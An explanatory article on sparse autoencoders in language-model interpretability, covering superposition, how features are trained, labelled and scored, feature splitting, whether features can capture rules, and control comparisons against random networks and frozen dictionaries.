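# Sparse autoencoder features: concepts, their composition across layers, and the search for rules

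## Sparse autoencoders, concepts and rules: the basic ideas

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and a single number often doesn't correspond to anything people can name. The SAE represents that list with a few active units from a very large set. Researchers call these units features, and many of them match recognisable concepts. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from 2024: a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to sycophantic praise, and one in OpenAI's GPT-4 that responds to remarks about people having flaws. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs.

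Researchers are trying to answer three questions. What do the features at one layer of a model show about what the model represents there? How does the model build the concepts in its later layers from those in its earlier layers, and why is this so hard to trace? And can anyone find the structures that contribute to a model's computation but aren't concepts, especially rules such as "repeat what followed this word last time"?

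### Inside a transformer

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each part computes an update and adds it to the vector it received. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer this way, leaving out a rescaling step:

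h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the layer's input and h″ is the output passed to the next layer. The running sum is called the residual stream. At any depth it equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added, so a late layer can use something that a very early layer added. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token.

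Attention carries information from one token to another, using several heads that work side by side. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It then takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token up to that point. A dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results, so vectors that point the same way give a large total. The head turns these totals into weights that sum to one, mixes the values in those proportions, and writes the mixture into the current token's stream. In "the keys to the cabinet", a head at "cabinet" could fetch information from "keys" that the subject is plural, which is needed to predict the next verb.

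The MLP works on each token separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights and b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets. W₁ typically turns the vector h into a much longer one. The function σ then acts on each entry individually; a common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each entry of this longer vector is a neuron. W₂ turns the neurons' values into an update for the stream.

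After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. A simple way to test whether an internal part of the model affects the output is to change that part and see which logits change.

### Why one neuron responds to several things

A model's individual neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that one neuron in a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

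Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered an explanation. Suppose that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the model represents the concept's presence by adding a vector in that direction. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other. To represent more concepts than that, a model can let the directions overlap, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts. This is the superposition hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a long vector into a shorter one and then recover the original. The best a purely linear network can do is keep the principal components, but adding a slight nonlinearity changes what the network can store.

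*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example with three feature directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. The dot product of any two is −½. The activation is the sum of the three directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. To read the strengths back, we take the dot product of the activation with each direction and apply ReLU.

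| Strengths stored | Dot products | Strengths recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is active, the overlap produces false readings for the other two, but these are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero. Recovery is exact, even though the three features share two dimensions. When two features are active at strength 1, each reduces the other's reading by half, so both come back at 0.5. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish it from the activation of an input with no features. Overlap is harmless only when few features are active at once. This is plausible for a language model, since features such as Korean text and HTTP requests rarely occur together.

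In the middle row, the activation still determines the feature strengths if at most two features can be active and none can be negative. Only one combination of strengths then produces that activation, and a program that searched for it would find 1 and 1. The loss comes from the crude readout. The same gap between linear readout and search appears at scale. Shi and colleagues explain that a single linear map needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of k to read back every combination of k active features, while decoders that search for a sparse solution need a width roughly proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor.

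Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though people have often treated them as proof. If two features at right angles, one per neuron, are both rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the features remain at right angles. Bricken and colleagues give another counterexample, with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, three tokens are equally likely whenever it is off, and the average loss (the penalty that training minimises) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, two tokens are equally likely whether it is on or off, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features, even without superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis,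 and recent work on individual neurons has challenged it.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If activations are sums of a few directions out of many, it should be possible to learn the directions from examples. An SAE attempts this with two steps. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

The decoder adds up the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength:

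x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

W is a learned matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and the directions d₁ to dₙ form the SAE's dictionary, which usually holds many more features than the activation has numbers. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations of the 512 neurons they studied.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

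The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using features, weighted by λ. Raising λ makes fewer features fire, so the list of active features is shorter and easier to interpret, but the reconstruction is worse. Researchers describe the resulting sparsity by L0, the average number of features active at once.

The aim is a small number of active features, but training penalises their total strength (the L1 penalty) because it works by following slopes, and a count has none. A tiny change to the weights almost always leaves the count the same, whereas it can change the total strength. Training could lower this penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the feature directions to match, so designers usually fix every direction at length 1. The penalty still pushes down the strengths of features that are plainly present,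 an effect known as shrinkage. A popular alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty, keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the others to zero. L0 is then at most k, and Barez and colleagues put common values between 32 and 150.

The encoder computes features with one matrix and one ReLU, much like the crude readout in the plane. Bricken and colleagues chose it over stronger methods partly because it can handle very large datasets. They also worried that a more powerful method might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

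The loss trains an SAE to rebuild each activation from a few features. It doesn't measure whether a feature matches a concept, so someone has to check that afterwards. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to collect the texts on which a feature fires and ask a language model what they have in common. The loss also doesn't measure how a feature affects the rest of the model. This is a weakness, but it makes those effects useful for checking the feature's label, because training didn't optimize for them.

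Ablation and steering are the two standard ways to run that check. To ablate a feature, a researcher sets its strength to zero, decodes, replaces the original activation with the result, and runs the model's remaining layers. If the feature stands for French, French words should become less likely and little else should change. Steering follows the same steps but increases the feature's strength. In Hussein and colleagues' example, a researcher strengthens a feature for cats and looks at how the model's answer changes. Both methods should be compared with the unedited reconstruction, because an imperfect reconstruction changes the output even when no feature has been edited.

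### Two meanings of composition

Researchers use the word "composition" for two different things, and confusing them makes the second of the three questions look easier than it is.

In one sense of composition, features add up at a single layer. An activation for a blue square may be the "blue" direction plus the "square" direction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) includes this in its definition of a linear representation, in which features combine by addition and a feature's intensity corresponds to the length of its vector. An additive code needs only six features to cover all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes. A well-known limitation is that a scene with a red circle and a blue square gives the same sum as one with a blue circle and a red square. A code with a separate unit for every coloured shape avoids this ambiguity because it can represent any set of them.

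It is hard to tell from outside which code a model uses. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) considers a network with one neuron for each pair of colour and shape. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, will predict "red" perfectly well in that network, although the network has no "red" feature. SAEs can make the opposite mistake. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) points out that an SAE with spare capacity might learn all nine coloured shapes when the model uses six separate colour and shape features. In the limit, the SAE could learn one feature for every training example, which would explain nothing.

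Composition of this sort also competes with superposition for space. Olah explains that a network with m on-off neurons can store about m features if they combine freely, but a number that grows exponentially with m if they never occur together. Real concepts lie in between, since most are absent most of the time and some pairs exclude each other. A network can therefore mix composition and superposition.

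Composition can also mean that the model computes a later feature from earlier ones. Suppose the strengths of "blue" and "square" are each 0 or 1. A neuron that computes ReLU(blue + square − 1) gives 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. W₂ can then write the result into the residual stream along a new direction, which need not resemble the direction for either feature. Later layers can treat "blue square" as a single feature. Attention also lets the model combine features from different tokens, even ones many sentences apart.

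An SAE trained at one layer does not capture this process. SAEs trained at two layers give a list of features for each, but finding out how the model gets from one to the other requires other methods, such as transcoders, which learn to reproduce what a layer computes. There are also theoretical reasons to expect computing answers to be harder than storing them. Shi and colleagues review a result showing that, for certain families of logical tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

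### Three tests for a rule

A rule maps conditions to outcomes and holds for many different contents. One example is "repeat what followed this word last time". If a text mentions "Tamsin Okafor" and later "Tamsin" again, this rule predicts "Okafor". It also works for any other name, including one that nobody has ever used. Unlike a concept such as "Korean text", which marks what is there, a rule connects whatever is there with what should follow.

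Good predictions alone do not show that a model has a rule, because enough memorised cases can imitate one. Three tests together make a reasonable standard for deciding whether it does.

For a model to have a rule, the same internal part should serve different contents. If one set of components handles "Tamsin" and an unrelated set handles "Boris", the model has two separate mechanisms that happen to agree. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit that one can identify across contexts, and this criterion extends the same requirement to rules.

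Changing the part should change the model's behaviour in the way the rule predicts. If the repeating part is ablated, the model should stop completing repeated names but still write grammatical English. If the ablation damaged everything the model does, it would show only that the part matters. This test is necessary because a feature can track a pattern perfectly and have no effect on what the model does. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on small models of artificial languages whose grammars are known exactly, including one of correctly nested brackets. They found that some features correlated with properties of the input but had no causal effect on the model's computation.

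The part should also work on cases that were not used to find it. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a scale of six strengths. The claim that someone can decode a value from the activations is near the bottom. The fifth level is an intervention that changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the sixth and strongest is an account that correctly predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to.

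Supposed reasoning features show why such tests are needed even when the texts on which a feature fires look convincing. Researchers often find these features by looking for ones that fire more on worked-out reasoning than on other text. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested them by inserting tokens to see whether surface cues could set a feature off, and by using a language model to search for counterexamples. It concluded that SAEs can favour simple cues that merely accompany reasoning. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, reports that steering the features changed benchmark results very little.

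### Representing a rule and carrying it out

A part that passes the three tests might be a feature, which is active on only some inputs, or a set of weights, which is the same on every input. If it is a set of weights, the model follows the rule without representing it.

Philosophers worked on this distinction long before language models. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, starts from Daniel Dennett's anecdote about a chess program. The designer of a rival program complained that it "thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program stated any such goal. Cummins then supposes that the program did contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". The program would represent the position on the board, because it stores the position and can reason from it. But it would execute the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band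 stretches when pulled without representing the rule "if pulled, stretch".

The rule might not even exist as an instruction. Cummins imagines a chess program that considers its weaker pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well. If the scoring rewards aggression, few opening moves will score well, so the program will bring its queen out early. The rule lies in the order of the steps, so a search of the program for anything about early queen moves would find nothing.

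Smith applies Dennett's version of the argument to SAEs. A chess-playing network probably represents the board, but it need not have a feature for the rule that knights move in an L, since a collection of circuits and heuristics could produce legal knight moves without one. Even if a feature did represent the rule, something would still have to apply it to the board. If that required another represented rule, the same problem would recur, so at some point the network must apply a rule without representing a further one. Smith also describes a counter that tracks how often a procedure has run, which is neither a rule nor a concept from the input. Such a counter could well have its own feature, but a list of the texts on which it fires would make little sense to anyone who didn't know the procedure.

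He criticized the assumption that everything a network computes is done using features with a nameable meaning, which he called the strong feature hypothesis. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that he should have called the hypothesis wrong outright, and that far fewer researchers now hold it. His argument still allows some rules to exist as features. A model that can either translate a word or give its opposite may well have a feature for which of the two the prompt requires, and moving that feature into another prompt should then switch the operation. But the weights still have to perform the translation. An SAE is applied to activations, not weights, so if a rule exists only in the weights, the SAE can at best supply features for the rule's conditions and outcome. The dictionary might contain features for "Tamsin has occurred before" and "the next word is Okafor", but none for the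 step from one to the other.

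## What features respond to: reading the dictionary of one layer

Researchers usually label a feature by looking for what the passages where it fires have in common. They don't change anything inside the model, so the evidence is purely observational.

### Writing and scoring a description

A large dictionary has too many features for people to read the passages for each one, so language models do most of the reading. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. They recorded a feature's activation on every token of 50,000 text fragments and converted the values to a scale from 0 to 10. They gave GPT-4 five of the twenty fragments on which the feature fired most strongly and had it write a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict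 the feature's value on each token of ten more fragments, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

The SAEs in this study mainly covered the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small model whose activations have 512 numbers each. The first five features in the dictionary for layer 1 give an idea of the quality:

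| What the feature fires on, according to GPT-4 | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of people's names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5 and, less strongly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The feature with the best score has two unrelated meanings. The score measures how well a description predicts the feature's activations, and a description that lists both meanings can predict them quite well.

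On average, SAE features scored higher than the stream's individual dimensions, random directions, and directions found by two older statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the last layer the SAE features were barely ahead. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in late layers, and that late features may be harder to describe from input text because they are often best explained by their effect on the output.

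The test was also fairly easy, since half the fragments contained strong activations and the other half mostly contained none. Scores fell considerably when all the fragments were random. Recent scoring methods are more demanding. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the model that writes the description weaker activations as well as the strongest ones, then uses a second model to test the description. The test includes passages where the feature does not fire but one with a similar direction does. Without these passages, a description as broad as "legal text" could score well by separating court reports from recipes, even if the feature fires only on case citations.

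### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues also used a human rater, one of the authors, who scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater looked at 412 groups of examples from the whole range of activation strengths. A score above 8 meant that the unit was quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis.

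A few features could be checked by counting tokens instead of relying on judgment. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the data, but 81% of the tokens on which one feature fired. That share was 98% when the feature fired strongly and 25% when it was barely active. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, so the weak activations were noisy but far from random.

Those figures measure specificity, which is how reliably the concept is present when the feature fires. The Arabic feature did less well on sensitivity, which is how reliably it fires when the concept is present. In a random sample, it missed five cases of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but a different Arabic feature fired on exactly those tokens.

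It was unclear whether these results would carry over to a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features in the larger dictionaries never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest, these made up 65% of the features, which left about 12 million working ones.

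The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It fires on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained no images. It fires more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 activations for each of four hand-picked features fitted the feature's description. Nearly all the strong activations fitted, while the weak ones fitted less well. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure, because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept, and checked it only informally.

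### The range of features

The early studies found features of very different kinds:

| Kind | Example | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | Apostrophes, though not in every context | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Token in a context | "the" in mathematical prose | Bricken and colleagues |
| Layout | A certain position in a list, whatever the item is | Templeton and colleagues |
| Place | Rwanda | Templeton and colleagues |
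| Person | Rosalind Franklin | Templeton and colleagues |
| Code | Errors in programs | Templeton and colleagues |
| Abstract theme | Inner conflicts and dilemmas | Templeton and colleagues |
| Disposition | Sycophantic praise | Templeton and colleagues |
| Promoting an output | Predicting the "19" in "COVID-19" | Bricken and colleagues |

The evidence is strongest where researchers wrote new texts to separate one explanation from another. The code-error feature first attracted attention because it fired on a variable misspelled "rihgt" in a Python program. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It fired on division by zero and on invalid function inputs, where nothing is misspelled, but not on typos in English prose, so it was not simply a typo feature either. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code,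 though probably not all of them.

Another feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It fires on "bar" when a program defines "bar" as addition, but not when the program defines it as multiplication. It also fires when "bar" only calls another function that adds. No list of words could produce this pattern, so the feature tracks what a function does. The pattern doesn't show how the model works out what a function does, or how the model adds.

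Features that promote an output can be hard to understand from their inputs alone. The mathematical "the" feature fires most strongly on "the", but also on words such as "special" and "this". These words have little in common except that a noun phrase often follows them, and the feature raises the logits of mathematical nouns such as "denominator". In a one-layer model, every feature's effect on the output can be read this way, because the only MLP writes almost directly to the logits. Bricken and colleagues used these effects as an independent check on descriptions based on activations. They gave Claude a feature's description and asked whether the feature promotes particular tokens. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

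### What strong examples leave out

A feature's strongest examples can make it look cleaner than it is. Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range of activations because they had seen many neurons that seemed to have one meaning in their top examples but turned out to have several at weaker activations. A description also depends on which texts were collected. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that performs well may fail when the data change.

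Strong activation is also a poor guide to importance. Templeton and colleagues prompted Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer. The feature for Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was among the ten with the largest effect but ranked 70th by activation.

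Conditions that stop a feature from firing are harder still to find, because its top examples include only passages on which it fired. Suppose a feature fires on apostrophes except in "don't" and "won't". Its top examples are all apostrophes, so "apostrophes" looks like a complete description, and the exception appears only if someone checks apostrophes on which the feature doesn't fire. Near-miss passages reveal exceptions only if some similar feature fires on them, so they can miss a condition such as "unless this name has already occurred". This is a serious gap in a search for rules, since some rules depend on something being absent.

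### Larger dictionaries, narrower features

What a feature responds to also depends on the size of its dictionary. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionary of 1 million features had one feature for San Francisco, the 4-million dictionary had two in its place, and the 34-million dictionary had eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting. The new features point in similar directions to the old one but represent more specific things.

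Bricken and colleagues followed one split in detail. Their dictionary of 512 features had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded more to letters and another to digits. The digit feature was less likely to predict another digit, which makes sense because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. The third feature seemed to follow no pattern until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces. It was firing on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

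Larger dictionaries split existing features into narrower ones and also add concepts that smaller dictionaries lack. For example, a group of earthquake features had no counterpart in the smallest Claude dictionary. The splits don't form a simple tree, because features may merge as well as divide from one dictionary size to the next. A broad feature may also stop firing on cases where a narrower one fires instead, a problem known as absorption.

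Whether a concept gets its own feature depends heavily on how often it occurs. Templeton and colleagues checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that in all four categories a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features to have that chance. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. The model may also identify something by combining broader features, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City.

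Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features which an unlimited dictionary would find, and that smaller dictionaries summarise it. In support, they noted that split features have different effects. The feature for "the" in mathematical prose promotes "denominator" and "theorem", whereas a narrower one for "the" in machine-learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier". SAE training does not use these effects, so they must come from the model. But a model that added a "the" direction to a machine-learning direction could show the same difference. We would expect splitting if the model has many narrow concepts, but also if the SAE is doing what Smith warned of in the coloured shapes example.

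### How many features are concepts?

Famous examples do not show what a typical feature looks like. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled features from several dictionaries for one layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. Each dictionary had 65,536 features and was trained on the same text. An ordinary, token-level SAE reconstructs the activation at each token. A chunk-level SAE receives the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs that average, and another predicts the average of a neighbouring passage.

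For each of 1,000 features per dictionary, a language model read ten passages from different documents on which the feature fired strongly, without knowing which SAE the feature came from. It put the feature into one of three groups:

- No reusable pattern covered at least six of the ten passages.
- A surface rule alone explained at least eight. Surface rules included exact words, fixed phrases, punctuation, markup and named entities.
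- A semantic or functional concept was the best explanation for at least six, and no surface rule was enough on its own.

Only the last group passed. It contained 172 of the 1,000 features from the standard token-level dictionary and 348 from Mean-Chunk. A second token-level dictionary, trained to keep some of its features consistent between neighbouring tokens, did no better than the first.

The 828 features that failed include clear surface patterns as well as features with no pattern at all. The count doesn't separate them, so it doesn't show that 83% of ordinary features are meaningless. The test is also strict about names. A feature that fires only on the word "Rwanda" would fail as a surface pattern, though many people would call Rwanda a concept. Still, most features in an ordinary dictionary aren't like the one for inner conflict, despite the impression the Claude examples give.

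Some of Mean-Chunk's advantage probably comes from averaging, which tends to remove the details of single words and keep the passage's topic. Chunk-level features are therefore good for describing passages but less useful for finding out what the model represents at a particular word.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether features for kinds of reasoning depend on cue words, a weakness that Ma and colleagues had found in supposed reasoning features. For example, a backtracking feature that depends on the word "wait" would miss "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" and respond wrongly to "Please wait by the entrance". The researchers tested one backtracking feature from each dictionary on passages rewritten to keep the backtracking but remove the cues. Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of them, and the token-level features detected under 5%. A large drop was likely for the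 token-level features, because the rewriting deliberately removed the words that activated them. On the original passages, across five kinds of reasoning, one of the token-level dictionaries detected the most.

### What a list of concepts doesn't say

Even if every feature had a clear meaning, a list of active features would not specify a thought. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes concepts from propositions, which can be true or false. "Golden Gate Bridge" is a concept, and "the Golden Gate Bridge is large" is a proposition. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, a system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Adding a negation feature to the list would not tell us which, because we would still need to know what was being negated. An additive code has the same problem with a red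 circle and a blue square, because it does not record which color belongs to which shape.

A system can also have different attitudes to the same proposition. It may represent an earthquake as something that has happened, as a goal, or as a supposition in an "if" sentence. Chalmers argues that anyone concerned with safety needs to know which attitude the system has.

He doesn't assume that all features are concepts. Some may stand for whole propositions, such as "this code is unsafe", and some might even encode attitudes, such as uncertainty. Others may correspond to properties of the system, and he suggests that the sycophancy feature could be one of these, since a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. The top examples don't quite fit that reading. They are lines in which other people flatter someone, including a toast to the Emperor Nero, so they show a feature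 that responds to flattery in text. Whether it also corresponds to a disposition of the model depends on how it affects the model's own answers.

A dictionary could not have a feature for every proposition, because there are too many. With 10,000 things and 1,000 properties, there are already 10 million propositions that assign one property to one thing. Chalmers thinks it more plausible that models combine representations of concepts, and that researchers will need a method for reading the combinations. He points to work by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to work out which name goes with which country. Together, the probes could recover a statement such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only for types of statement that the researchers had chosen in advance.

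### Are features basic units of meaning?

*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) argues against treating a dictionary as a list of the parts from which a model builds the meanings of words. On that view, "king" might consist of "masculine", "royal" and "leader", each to some degree. The alternative is holism, on which a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit holism well, since they place words with similar meanings close together.

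One argument for the parts view is that an SAE rebuilds each activation by adding features together, so the features must be what the activation consists of. Grindrod replies with an analogy. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical, and we could rebuild many words from a shared stock of them. Yet we would learn nothing from the columns about what the words mean. Successful reconstruction shows that features are parts of an activation, but we need further evidence to conclude that they are parts of a meaning.

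Grindrod then examines the features active on the word "growing" in *Moby-Dick*. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, only four are noticeably active. They respond to forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and verbs involving the body. These features give some information about the word's role in the sentence, but the "grow" feature carries nearly all of the word's core meaning, so they hardly break that meaning down.

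Random samples of features from a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, look no more like a basic vocabulary. The labels include references to salt, air conditioning systems, sports injuries, the "namespace" keyword in code, and aviation regulations. A second sample came from Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to make some groups of features more general than others. It also contained few obvious building blocks. Feature splitting makes the problem worse, because a dictionary with tens of millions of features has more entries than the language has words. Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful units on a par with words and belong in the same network of similarities.

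The samples are good evidence that these dictionaries are not lists of semantic primitives. They are weaker evidence about the model, because the designers chose the dictionary sizes and automated labels describe the texts on which a feature fires rather than its parts. A specific concept can also be basic. For example, a model might well use "salt" as a single unit without building it from anything else at that layer. "Sports injuries" looks more like a compound of "sports" and "injuries", but the label would be the same whether or not the model combines the two.

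## Control comparisons: random networks, random dictionaries and repeated training

A readable feature is evidence about a model only if the same procedure would not have found something equally readable regardless. To check this, researchers need a control, a case where they know that what they are looking for is absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper argues that interpretability also produces false positives, and that researchers should test each finding against the same network with random weights.

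### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this comparison for SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each model, they made several versions that had learned little or nothing. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. Another kept the trained starting vectors for the tokens and randomised the layers. A third was the model before training. The researchers ran all the versions on the same real text.

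A language model described 100 features from each SAE in the usual way. It was then shown passages with some tokens marked, and used each description to judge whether the right tokens were marked. In the smallest Pythia model, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest the scores overlapped. The result for the smallest model fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

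Heap and colleagues also tested a version of the trained model in which every occurrence of a token, such as "Rwanda", got a fresh random starting vector. The scores fell almost to chance, although the layers were fully trained. A high score therefore seems to require that each token has a consistent starting vector. A random network meets that requirement. Its layers scramble the vector for "Rwanda" in much the same way each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for it.

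This supports the best defence of SAEs, that they correctly describe structure a random network passes on from the text. Heap and colleagues raise this defence themselves. They also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained models, while features in the random ones tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth. So the SAEs did find something different in the trained models that the description scores did not reflect. In toy networks, random layers could preserve sparse structure in their input or even add to it, but Heap and colleagues left open which happens in transformers.

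The result matters most for simple features. A feature for the word "Rwanda" is very little evidence of what a model has learned, because a random network could also produce one. It is much harder to explain in this way a feature that fires on "bar" only when a program defines "bar" as addition. The result also depends on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess, where SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that rare words correspond to concepts in language, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

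### Dictionaries with random parts

Another control leaves the language model alone and handicaps the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- With a frozen decoder, the feature directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights fix the pattern that each feature responds to. Training can change only the feature's threshold and its direction.
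- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of length 1. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.)

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where activations have 2,304 dimensions, and dictionaries of 73,728 features. The soft-frozen limit is so strict that the chance that even one feature could reach an arbitrary direction in that space is below 10⁻³¹⁵.

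The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the strongest feature activations across a batch of tokens, here about 160 per token. Explained variance is the share of variation in the model's activations that the reconstruction captures. Probing picks the single feature that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, and measures how accurately that feature sorts them; guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing copies feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan. Its score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves others, such as the language people speak in Paris.

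| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones is too strong, because no single restricted SAE matches them on every measure. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but does badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on editing but does badly on probing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs of each kind, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two kinds of SAE perform equally well.

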